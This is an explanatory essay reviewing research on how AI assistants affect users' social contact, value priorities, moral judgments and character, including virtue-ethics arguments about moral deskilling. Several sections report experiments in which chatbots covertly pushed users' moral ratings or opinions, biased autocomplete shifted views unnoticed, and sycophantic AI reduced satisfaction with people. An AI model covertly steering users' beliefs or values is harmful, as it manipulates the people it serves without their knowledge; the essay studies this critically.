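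Personalisation seemed to affect how comfortable people were asking others for advice. After the five days, people who had used the model without personal information, or the one with a memory, had become less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts. People whose model had a questionnaire profile showed no such decline. The researchers suggest that a model drawing on a long profile feels like a machine and so makes a poor substitute for a person, whereas one that remembers yesterday's chat feels more like a friend. But this doesn't explain the decline among people who used the model without personal information. The difference between that group and the profile group was statistically clear only for asking experts.

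The decline is consistent with a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with human interaction. In the DeepMind trial, people also became more accepting of others seeking friendship from chatbots and telling them intimate things. Five days is a short time for such views to change, and asking the questions repeatedly may have caused some of the shift.

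### Taking the assistant away

Unlike these trials, which all gave people conversations with an AI, the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues took assistants away from people who already used them. It is the best evidence so far on ordinary use. More than 84% of its participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. If the assistant was replacing contact with other people, it was mostly doing so while helping with work and errands.

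Besides feeling less lonely, people who gave up AI for two weeks reported more frequent in-person contact than the one-day group (by 0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (by 0.10). In short daily surveys, they also reported more social interactions, and the gap widened over the two weeks. The overall difference in time spent socialising was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), although it also grew over that period. Satisfaction with social contact rose, but chance could explain the increase.

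Several other things did not change detectably. People spent about as long working as before, and neither their mood nor their general well-being improved.

The participants' own explanations were mixed. Asked how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the two-week group described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a mixed or negative change. The clearest examples of displacement came from the 7.7% who mentioned asking other people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as recipes from family or ideas from colleagues. But 9.2% attributed the improvement to more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices, and giving up almost any absorbing app might have the same effect.

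The effect on loneliness was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but their daily minutes of AI use made no difference. This pattern would make sense if the assistant takes over small requests one at a time, since it would have taken over more of them after two years than after two months. However, people who signed up early may also differ in other ways, and people's estimates of their daily minutes may be too rough to reveal a link.

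Two weeks after the experiment, the people who had gone without AI for longer were still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, differences that had not appeared when the experiment ended. They reported using AI less, by 0.43 standard deviations, but the usage records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or time. The records cover only about half of the participants and vary a lot, so they could miss a modest reduction. People may also have believed they had cut down when they hadn't.

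If use went back to normal, lower use cannot explain why people remained less lonely. Renewed contact might explain it, because a friend who gets calls for two weeks is likely to ring back in the third. Or the two-week group may have kept answering surveys in the way they thought fitted the study.

### Displacement, better access or a wish to please

Zhao and colleagues favour displacement as the explanation: the assistant takes the place of other people even when users don't want company from it. In an exploratory analysis, they found that more time socialising after the first week, and greater satisfaction with it, partly accounted for lower loneliness at the end. Participants were not randomly assigned to socialise more, however, so the order of events is at best suggestive evidence that socialising reduced loneliness. The trial by Fang and colleagues found no effect on social contact,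 but it compared different ways of using ChatGPT and everyone in it kept access, so it could not have detected displacement that happened equally in all its groups.

A more favourable reading is that assistants help people who would otherwise have no help. Shi and colleagues point out that many people turn to AI for support because no one is free, or because they fear being judged. On this reading, a growing preference for AI would mean that people had found a useful source of help.

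The 28-day figures only partly fit this reading. Learning that an assistant can help gives people a reason to consider it as another option, but not to stop turning to humans. In the free-choice group, preference for AI rose by 9.5 points and preference for humans fell by 5.4, so at least some people were adding an option. In the personal group, preference for AI rose by 11.6 points and preference for humans fell by 10.3, which looks much more like substitution.

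People who turn to AI because they have no one else may also get less from it. In the five-minute experiments, people rated the AI clearly above a human only if they had asked for the AI. When people had wanted a human, their ratings of the AI were mostly no higher than those for human partners, even though its replies scored as equally empathetic in both cases on an automated check. They still became more likely to choose an AI next time. For people with nobody to talk to, an AI that is only as good as a stranger may be much better than nothing, but none of these trials made that comparison. In the student trial, the chatbot left people in a less negative mood than journaling did, but only texting another student reduced loneliness.

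Longer studies are harder to interpret. 404 Media describes research that followed more than 2,000 people for a year and linked higher chatbot use to greater loneliness. Findings covered by PsyPost suggest the link may run both ways, with lonely people seeking out chatbots and then becoming lonelier. That would fit both displacement and better access, but the researchers urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

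Participants became less lonely on average when the assistant was taken away for a fortnight, which suggests that most users don't rely on assistants because they have nobody else. However, the people with the fewest alternatives were probably the least willing to join an experiment that took AI away. A minority may also have been miserable during the fortnight, even though the average improved.

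The remaining possibility is that participants told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Anyone who gives up AI for two weeks can guess that the study is about whether life is better without it. The one-day comparison group reduces this problem, since both groups gave something up, but the two-week group gave up more and earned a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. A larger share of the one-day group also dropped out, with 74% completing the final survey of the intervention, compared with 86% of the two-week group. The researchers corrected for this, but such corrections rely on assumptions about the people who left.

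A wish to please probably isn't the whole explanation, because people trying to give the right answer would likely have reported a better mood too, and mood did not change. Kirk and colleagues also tested whether people would choose to spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI. About 44% did, and the odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one, although this again compares two separate trials.

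The evidence that people's stated preferences shift after personal conversations with an AI assistant is fairly convincing. It is plausible that ordinary use also displaces contact with other people, but the evidence comes mainly from one experiment, which found small effects and relied on self-reported contact. None of these trials recorded whom people actually phoned or messaged in the months after they began asking an assistant for advice, so they can't show whether people who choose "AI" on a survey phone their friends any less.

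## How conversations shift values and moral judgments, and whether the shifts add up

Ringing Carol less often is a change in Joan's preferences. The conversations she has with the assistant instead may also be changing what she thinks is right or important. Suppose her brother asks for another loan. Joan cares about him and about her savings, and she asks the assistant how to reply. The chat might lead her to favour one over the other just for that evening, or it might affect how she answers every such request from then on. Researchers have begun to test both possibilities, mostly by studying a single conversation.

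### Schwartz's circle of values

Many psychologists who study values use a theory by Shalom Schwartz, which arranges 19 values in a circle. People who hold one value strongly tend to hold neighbouring values strongly too, as with achievement and power. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, so someone who puts power first will usually rank care for others lower.

The personal side of the circle concerns a person's own interests and contains two groups of values, openness to change (independence, novelty and pleasure) and self-enhancement (achievement and power). The social side concerns relations with others and contains conservation (security, tradition and conformity) and self-transcendence (care for other people and the wider world).

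Schwartz's questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, contains 57 short portraits of people, such as someone who wants to be very successful. Respondents rate how much each portrait resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Some people give high marks to nearly everything, so researchers subtract each respondent's average mark from their scores. If Joan's average mark is 4.2 and her average for the achievement and power portraits is 3.6, her self-enhancement score is −0.6. The scores therefore measure how important each value is to her relative to her other values. If she later marks achievement higher, her other scores drop slightly, even if she cares about those values as much as before.

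A person's answers to questions about her values would reflect both her lasting ranking of those values and the priorities that her latest decision brought to mind. Those priorities best predict what she chooses at that moment. To find out whether the ranking or the priorities have changed, researchers have to ask again after she has turned to something else.

### A neutral chat and a brief shift

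Rahman and colleagues measured the values of their 200 American advice-writers after each of three dilemmas, using a different third of the questionnaire each time. Only the second dilemma involved AI. Compared with reading the fixed text, the neutral "thinking partner" chat shifted priorities towards personal focus by d = 0.51 with ChatGPT, 0.46 with Claude and 0.37 with Gemini.

Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement, as people rated success and status as more important. Scores for self-transcendence also fell, but mostly because people's average ratings had risen. Their raw ratings of caring for others changed little.

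After the third dilemma, the chat groups were within a tenth of a point of the comparison group. About two-thirds of this convergence came from the chat groups moving back towards their starting point. The rest came from the comparison group, which drifted towards personal focus without any chat, perhaps because all three dilemmas set someone's own interests against those of a partner or family. The chat groups therefore did not quite return to where they had started.

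It is also unclear how much of the shift came from the conversation itself. Chatting took nearly four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, and the extra time spent considering a job offer might make anyone think more about success. The researchers didn't score people's recommendations, so it is unknown whether the shift changed their advice. People's opinions of the assistant did not predict who shifted, which suggests that Joan couldn't judge a chat's influence on her by how good it seemed.

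A shift that fades in minutes still matters if the person makes a decision in that time, as Joan does when she replies to her brother straight from the chat. Shifts can also last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others, and researchers could still detect its effects four weeks later. But unlike the thinking partner, that exercise deliberately targeted one value.

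### A moral judgment two weeks later

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight actions were, from 1 to 9. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four scenarios, the chatbot had secret instructions to shift the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each scenario again right after the conversation, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

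| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Pushed towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Harmless chat | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The middle row covers only the 26 people who had rated at least one of the relevant scenarios leniently enough to be pushed towards strictness.

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and stayed there. But the chatbot always argued for moving towards the middle of the scale. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If Joan rates the manager 8 on a day when her own boss has annoyed her, she will probably give a rating closer to her usual 7 two weeks later, with or without a chatbot.

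The main comparison with the harmless chats can't rule out regression to the mean, because it averages high first ratings, which tend to fall, with low ones, which tend to rise. In their supplement, Teng and colleagues therefore split the scenarios from the harmless chats by whether they were first rated above or below 5. Five minutes later, neither group's ratings had changed significantly, while the ratings the chatbot targeted had moved in both directions (p = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness). Regression therefore doesn't explain the immediate effect.

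The two-week result is much less secure. Between the second and third ratings, scores fell significantly for the comparison scenarios that people had first rated above 5, as expected from regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets of ratings was closing. If the persuasion had lasted in full, the lowered ratings should also have fallen further through regression.

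The supplement doesn't report the decisive comparison, which is between the change from first to last rating in the persuaded scenarios and the same change in comparison scenarios that started equally high. In the strict direction, the difference between persuaded and comparison scenarios after the conversation was not significant, and the groups were small. Some of the effect may well have lasted, but the study can't show how much.

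The study also lacks a group that discussed the same scenarios with a chatbot that wasn't trying to change their judgments. Five minutes of thinking about why a manager might promote a relative could soften an extreme judgment without any persuasion. Despite the paper's title, a judgment about one manager is also narrower than a value such as fairness. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers shifted much less consistently, which suggests that the conversations didn't change their overall moral outlook.

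### Writing with a biased assistant

Joan mostly uses her assistant for writing, and people may be influenced by the text they produce as well as by the arguments they read. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two groups received suggestions for continuing each sentence from GPT-3, which the researchers had set to favour one side.

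Afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favourable version said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (d = 0.22). The critical version moved opinions the other way by d = 0.19. People wrote 63% of their sentences without taking any suggestion, so they were not just accepting whatever appeared. Even when the suggestions contradicted their views, only 30% noticed the slant.

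*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing, and those who received biased autocomplete suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. Reading a list of the AI's arguments before writing had a weaker effect on another group. About 30% of the people who received biased suggestions accepted none of them, but their opinions also shifted.

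The earlier study had not asked for people's opinions in advance, so in the second experiment the researchers recorded them weeks before the writing task. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with the biased assistant moved from their starting positions towards the AI's, while those who wrote alone did not.

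The researchers also told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. This may be because people who know a suggestion leans one way still can't tell how much it changed their opinion. Most participants who received suggestions also saw no bias to correct for. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

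This suggests that small print under the chat window may not protect users. However, the researchers made these assistants argue for one side almost all the time, and an ordinary assistant is probably less one-sided. The researchers also measured only short-term effects, so it is unknown whether the new opinions lasted.

### Beliefs that stayed changed

The best evidence of lasting change comes from conversations in which an AI used facts to argue against a particular belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to each person's reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

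*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reproduced the immediate drop in belief with another 2,193 people. Regression to the mean could also have lowered ratings in this study, because it included only people who rated their theory at 50 or more out of 100. To measure how far belief would fall anyway, the researchers had one group discuss an unrelated topic.

The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect persisted when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, when they roughly halved the length of its replies, and when they replaced the dialogue with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or arguments.

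It is less clear whether such conversations change a person's wider outlook. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran similar dialogues within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants' belief in their own theories fell by about 7 points out of 100 in both cases. One to two months later, the researchers asked participants about a different event. Those from the Trump experiment were less likely to suspect that someone was hiding the truth about a second attempt on his life. Those from the Kirk experiment were as suspicious as the comparison group about an attack on a church, although they scored slightly lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

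Political opinions seem to revert faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with GPT-4o, which had instructions to persuade them, and 36–42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that only 14% of the AI's effect remained when the researchers contacted people again. In a related study, conversations meant to raise money for charity had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

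### Why some shifts fade and others last

The simplest explanation for the shift after a neutral chat is that the replies gave some considerations more space than others. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people's advice contained more words and ideas from their own chat than from someone else's chat about the same dilemma. But people who reused more of their chat did not shift more in their values, so this explanation remains unproven.

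Being reminded of something makes it come to mind more easily for a while, which psychologists call accessibility. If the chat mainly made success and status more accessible, its influence should weaken once a new dilemma brings other things to mind, and this is roughly what happened. The influence of facts should last longer, because someone who learns why a piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is wrong can still know it two months later, when the conversation is no longer fresh.

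People may also come to believe what they have written, either because it is uncomfortable to have argued for something they don't believe or because they infer their opinion from their own words, much as people infer a goal from a habit. Either would explain why writing with suggestions had more effect than reading the same side's arguments in a list. Both explanations fit less well with the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, unless the suggestions influenced what they typed themselves. This matters for daily use because Joan sends the assistant's drafts under her own name, to people who will expect her to stand by them.

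### When small shifts add up

A simple model shows how much depends on fading. Suppose that each conversation pushes a person's priorities by an amount p, always in the same direction, and that a share r of the total shift survives until the next conversation. If T is the total just after a conversation, then

new T = r × old T + p

The total shift, T, stops growing when each push only replaces what has faded since the last one. This happens at T = p/(1 − r), where p is the size of each push and r is the fraction of the total that remains by the next push. With p = 0.1 standard deviations and r = 0.5, the total goes from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175 and levels off at 0.2. With r = 0.95, it levels off at 2 standard deviations.

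| Share surviving (r) | After 10 conversations | After 50 conversations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 | None |

A shift of 2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population past about 98% of people. The same small push can therefore have a trivial or very large effect over time, depending on how much repeated shifts add up, which a single-session experiment cannot measure.

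For value priorities, the only evidence here on r is the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, where r seems to be close to zero. For opinions, r is clearly higher. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had instructions to present social media favourably, which shifted their attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later, 0.101 standard deviations of that shift remained, or 60%.

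The value of r also depends on how often people have the relevant conversation. If opinions fade at a steady rate and 60% of a shift remains after three weeks, about 97.6% remains from one day to the next. With a daily push, the ceiling would be roughly 42 times p. With one push a fortnight, which is about how often Joan's messages concern relationships or herself, 71% remains from one push to the next and the ceiling is about 3.5 times p. The one-month figures for political opinions give a ceiling of 30 to 35 times p with daily pushes.

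These multiples are probably much too high, because p is unlikely to stay constant. A constant daily push of 0.168 would eventually move people by 7 standard deviations, which is absurd. A fact that has already changed someone's mind has little effect when they hear it again, and people who already agree have less room to move. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help show how quickly the push weakens. In the study, 770 Italians discussed one topic with the same model in four weekly sessions and reported after each how far it had changed their views. However, everyone talked to an AI, so the data cannot show how much opinions would have changed without one.

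The calculation also assumes that every push goes in the same direction, and the result depends heavily on this. If each push of 0.1 is equally likely to go either way, the pushes mostly cancel. Even with r = 0.95, a person would typically end up only about 0.3 standard deviations from where they started, compared with 2.0 when every push goes the same way. If 60% of the pushes go one way and 40% the other, the average shift levels off at 0.4 standard deviations.

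An AI's influence can add up when it always pushes in the same direction. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and each time saw the answer of an AI with a consistent bias. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and their own judgments became more biased.

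Assistants might also push users in a consistent direction in ordinary use. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people towards personal focus, and Rahman and colleagues suspect this reflects the Western, individualist outlook that other researchers have found in commercial models. But every chat in that experiment opened with the same question and concerned the same kind of conflict. Joan, by contrast, asks about invoices, rashes and school complaints, and the advice she gets could emphasise caution one day and ambition the next.

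Other patterns would limit the total shift or change its direction. The chatbot used by Teng and colleagues pushed people toward the midpoint of the scale from either side, so a hundred such conversations would bring them to about 5 and keep them there. A sycophantic assistant would push each user further in the direction they already leaned, which could change individuals a lot without moving the average.

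### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closest to directly testing whether the shifts add up. They built an assistant with web search and a phone app, and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the researchers instructed one group's assistant to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary version.

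After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the estimated change was about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Some of the people with the ordinary version then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. The comparison favors the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. But even if 40% of that effect faded over the following three weeks, as in the social media test, it would still be about six times as large as the effect of the hidden arguments.

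The hidden persuasion failed mainly because it rarely occurred. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but basic income came up in only two or three conversations per person over the eight weeks. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, and the share rose to 60%. Weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect, but with so few attempts at persuasion, there was little effect to accumulate.

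Passing remarks also seem to have much less effect than conversations about the subject. If each mention of basic income had worked as well as the paid discussions of social media, two or three mentions should have left a shift of roughly 0.2 standard deviations after some of the effect faded. The actual shift was about a sixth of that.

This is good evidence that an assistant can't do much to shift opinions on a particular policy without being obvious about it. Values are different because they come up far more often. Joan may go a year without mentioning basic income, but every question about her brother, her employer or the colleague who pads his hours requires some balance between her own interests and other people's. An assistant with a slight, consistent lean could influence her in all of these conversations without steering her towards any subject. The effect would probably be weaker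 than that of deliberate persuasion, and it might fade between conversations as quickly as it did for the advice-writers. To find out, researchers would have to vary an assistant's emphasis on one value for months and then measure people's priorities some days after they last used it.

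## How practice forms character, according to virtue ethics

A year of conversations with an AI assistant could leave a person's values unchanged but still change how well they live up to them. People can care about honesty and be bad at it, just as they can love music and play it badly. Virtue ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies what good character is and how people develop it, and its oldest answer is that they develop it through practice. If so, people's character may depend partly on which acts they stop doing for themselves once they have an assistant.

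### Becoming just by doing just acts

Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BCE), separates intellectual virtue, which people get mainly from teaching, from moral virtue, which they get from habit. People are born with only the capacity for moral virtue. A stone falls by nature, and nobody could train it to rise by throwing it up ten thousand times. People have eyesight before they use it, but they acquire a virtue by exercising it. Aristotle writes that "we become just by doing just acts", in the same way that builders learn by building and lyre players by playing the lyre.

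Practice can also make people worse. Playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, and people become unjust through how they deal with others, or cowardly through how they act in danger. So each time Joan answers her brother, well or badly, she is practising that way of answering. The traits people build through practice also make further practice easier. Food and exercise make a person strong, and a strong person can take more of both. Likewise, standing firm makes people braver, which makes it easier to stand firm.

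Practice changes people's feelings as well as their actions. Aristotle treats the pleasure or pain people take in what they do as a sign of their character. If two people turn down a third drink, one gladly and the other resentfully, only the first is temperate. A good upbringing therefore teaches people to enjoy the right things and to find the wrong ones painful.

If Joan must do just acts to become just, she seems to need to be just already. Aristotle answers with an example from grammar. Someone who writes a correct sentence by chance or "at the suggestion of another" isn't thereby a grammarian, because a grammarian writes it from their own knowledge. To act justly in the full sense, a person must not only know what they are doing but also choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm and settled character. Beginners can do what a just person would do before they meet these conditions,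 and they come to meet them by doing it often.

The last step, in which a person comes to do the right thing for its own sake, is the hardest to believe. Many people pay their taxes correctly for forty years without ever reaching that point.

### How practice could teach someone to care

In the classic essay *Aristotle on learning to be good*, Burnyeat (1980) tries to explain how practice forms character, using Aristotle's distinction between "the that" and "the because". A child hears from a parent that sharing is fair, which is "the that". Understanding why it is fair is "the because", and it comes much later. In between, the child shares under guidance and discovers that the parent was right. Burnyeat thinks pleasure makes this discovery possible. People haven't really learned that an act is worth doing until they enjoy doing it for what it is, and learning to enjoy it takes practice.

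But beginners often don't enjoy practicing a virtue. Admitting a mistake, for example, is very unpleasant at first and still unpleasant after much practice. On a rival reading of Aristotle, people learn mostly from the pain of getting things wrong, which starts as fear of punishment and later becomes shame and regret.

The two readings differ on what an assistant could disrupt. If Burnyeat is right, Joan has to do the difficult thing herself often enough to start liking it. If people learn through shame and regret, she has to find out how badly a clumsy message was received, and an assistant that smooths every message will prevent that.

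### Virtue as a skill

Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), compares virtue to a practical skill such as playing the piano, and contrasts both with routine. Someone who drives the same way to work every day soon barely notices the drive. An expert pianist doesn't think about each finger either, but she knows how she wants the piece to sound and adjusts as she plays. Routine always produces the same reaction, whereas skill and virtue produce one that suits the situation. That is why Aristotle thought courage showed best in sudden alarms, when there is no time to prepare. The blogger David MacIver quotes Annas's central passage in *Revisiting Intelligent Virtue* (2021).

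Annas thinks a skill develops this way only if learners need to learn from people who are already good at it and have a "drive to aspire". Learners with this drive want to understand the point of what they do, to do it for themselves instead of copying, and to keep improving.

In *Virtue, Skill and Vice* (2015), Annas also answers the worry about enjoyment by defining pleasure as acting without inner resistance, rather than as a pleasant feeling. Her earlier example of a vegetarian who comes to enjoy going without meat didn't convince MacIver, a former vegetarian. Meat stopped appealing to him, but he never enjoyed not eating it. Under Annas's 2015 definition, losing his appetite for meat would be enough to count as pleasure.

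The strong habits that psychologists study continue after the reason for them has gone, as with the stale popcorn, whereas a virtue should respond better to reasons as it grows. Suppose Joan rings the firm's clients every Friday and tells them honestly how their building work is going. After a year, she does it without effort. An observer couldn't tell whether she had formed a habit or become more honest until her circumstances changed.

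| What changes | If the calls are only a habit | If they come from honesty |
|---|---|---|
| A client asks for emails instead, and only about problems | Joan catches herself dialling on Friday | She emails when there is a problem |
| She learns on a Tuesday that the builders have fitted the wrong beams | Nothing prompts her until Friday | She tells the client that day |
| The client has just gone into hospital | She gives the usual report | She asks how the client is, and saves the beams for later |
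| Her employer wants her to hide a delay | She makes the call as usual and leaves the delay out | She objects, or at least finds it hard to comply |

The same year of calls could produce some of each. The habit may even help, because it gets Joan to call on Fridays when she would rather not, and she then has to work out what to say. Repetition threatens character only when it removes the need for judgement as well as effort.

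Annas expects learners to be able to explain why they act as they do, which many kind people would struggle to do. Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, recalls that his parents gave him a good moral education with little discussion of the traditional virtues, talking mostly about what people owe each other. He also worries that Annas's account points people towards their own virtue when they should care about other people's good for its own sake.

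### Moral deskilling

If practice forms character, a technology could weaken character by taking over tasks that gave people practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor made this argument about automated weapons in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). Sociologists had used the word "deskilling" for machinists' loss of skill when factories brought in automated machine tools, and Vallor extended it to moral skills.

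She argues that virtue depends on skill. Honest people want to tell the truth, and they also know whom to tell, when, how and how much. They can learn this only through repeated practice, at first with the help of someone who is already honest. If a machine takes over the tasks in which people practise, they therefore lose the chance to learn. Someone who sincerely wants to act well will often fail without the skill. But skill alone isn't enough, because a cruel person may read other people as well as a tactful one does.

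Supervision doesn't remove the problem. Militaries sometimes promise to keep a human "on the loop", watching the system and able to step in, but Vallor thinks soldiers could still lose their moral skills. Joan is in a similar position when she reads a draft before sending it. She can catch a bad message, but she gets little practice at writing well herself.

Vallor later applied the argument to robot carers, as *Rituals and Machines* (2019) explains. A good nurse knows what a patient needs and how to give it in a way that comforts them, which takes experience with patients. Nurses would lose that experience if robots did the caring. Vallor doesn't oppose robot carers altogether, because a robot that took over only the most exhausting tasks could leave nurses with more energy for their patients. Similarly, an assistant that writes Joan's invoices might leave her time to ring her brother.

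*Rituals and Machines* adds that practice needs suitable feedback as well as repetition. Ghostwritten messages spoil the feedback. When Joan sends Carol a message that the assistant wrote, a warm reply teaches Joan that the assistant writes well, and if Carol is hurt, Joan can blame the draft.

The argument shows how deskilling could happen, but not how often it does. Vallor calls that an empirical question and says the answer depends on how people use each technology. She notes that computers have freed many office workers from filing and copying so they could do more demanding work. People had a similar worry in the 1920s, when they feared that the telephone would leave everyone isolated and unable to deal with each other.

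How much useful practice Joan loses depends largely on which occasions the assistant takes over. Few of her messages to it are about relationships or herself, and she must deal with people face to face thousands of times a year, so by number she loses very little practice. But if those messages concern the hardest conversations of her year, she may lose most of the practice that would have challenged her.

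Age probably matters too. Joan learned to apologise decades before she had an assistant, so she has a skill to lose. Charles Ess, who writes about the ethics of digital media, also worries about people who never learn such skills. That fits Aristotle's view that the habits people form in youth make "all the difference".

### Whether it matters how people treat a chatbot

People give AI assistants orders, interrupt them and ignore their questions. Apart from any deskilling, some philosophers think that treating an assistant in such ways could affect the user's character, even if the assistant feels nothing. Miyahara and Shimizu, in *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, distinguish two arguments for this view.

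The moral cultivation argument concerns the effects of practice. Cappuccio and colleagues point out that people who talk to a voice assistant are always in charge and never face judgement or questions. Getting used to that could make them more self-indulgent and less empathetic with other people. Under the moral character argument, an act matters for what it already reveals about a person. Only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, so doing it for pleasure is bad even if it makes the person no crueller. Because motive matters, a Boston Dynamics video of researchers kicking a robot to show how stable it was doesn't suggest that they enjoyed hurting things.

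Miyahara and Shimizu doubt the cultivation argument because it needs evidence that habits formed with machines carry over to people. Conversations with chatbots differ a lot from those with humans, and research on whether violent video games make players more violent has given mixed results. Habit research partly supports their doubt, since habits depend on particular cues. However, Joan types to Carol and to the assistant on the same phone, sometimes in the same minute. Her habits seem more likely to carry over than those of someone playing a violent video game, though this is only a guess based on the similarity of the cues.

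Miyahara and Shimizu also apply the character argument to people who show AI too much compassion. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, concluded after months of conversations with the company's language model LaMDA that it was sentient and deserved moral treatment. LaMDA's replies had included statements that it had feelings and wanted Google to consider its well-being. Compassion might seem to require listening to such requests, as a compassionate person would if somebody asked for better treatment. Miyahara and Shimizu reply that virtue also requires practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, and that taking such requests at face value is excessive compassion.

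They think a wise user resists the immediate impression that there is a mind on the other side and remembers what prompted the reply. When a researcher asked GPT-3 what it was like being a squirrel, it answered that it was very exciting. Lemoine's questions had invited LaMDA's answers in much the same way. Their argument assumes that chatbots have no feelings, which they take to be what experts broadly believe. It also covers only whether to take a chatbot's requests seriously, so it does not imply that enjoying abusing one is acceptable.

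Remembering the prompt is useful for many questions besides those about machine feelings. If the assistant tells Joan that her brother is taking advantage of her, she should recall how she described him in her prompt.

Tom Stapleford of the University of Notre Dame describes a dilemma in ThinkND's *Finding Virtue in the Generative Revolution*. Saying "please" to a chatbot keeps up a good habit but makes it more tempting to treat the machine as a person. Leaving it out reminds the user that the chatbot is a machine, but the user could become curt with people too. The dilemma is sharpest for people who are polite out of routine. Someone whose politeness comes from paying attention to whoever they are talking to should be able to send an assistant three blunt words and then write kindly to a person.

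### Two ways to write an apology

In *Psychological Sciences researcher*, a commentary for Purdue University, Tay, Vold and Anderson consider someone who has forgotten a friend's birthday and asks a chatbot how to apologise. They write that current chatbots produce a good apology in seconds. They would prefer one that offered to help but first asked how the user felt about what had happened and what the user wanted to express.

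Suppose Joan has the usual kind of assistant and Ruth has one that asks questions. Both forget a friend's birthday and end up sending the same well-judged apology. They use their assistants for every apology they owe, perhaps twenty a year.

Both have done what a considerate person would do, but Joan did it at another's suggestion, like someone who writes a correct sentence without knowing grammar. Ruth had to put into words what she did and what she wants to tell her friend. She may notice that she mainly wants the friend to stop being cross, which is different from being sorry. She also spent a few uncomfortable minutes thinking about what she did, which matters if people learn from shame and regret. The difference between the cousins should show when the friend brings up the birthday over dinner and neither can use her phone.

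Ruth has also practised judging how much to apologise on each occasion. Aristotle remarks that if ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two too little, the trainer won't automatically prescribe six, because the right amount depends on the athlete. Similarly, a stock apology may be too abject for a late reply or too light for a missed funeral. Joan still gets some of this practice as an editor, because she can reject a draft that seems wrong.

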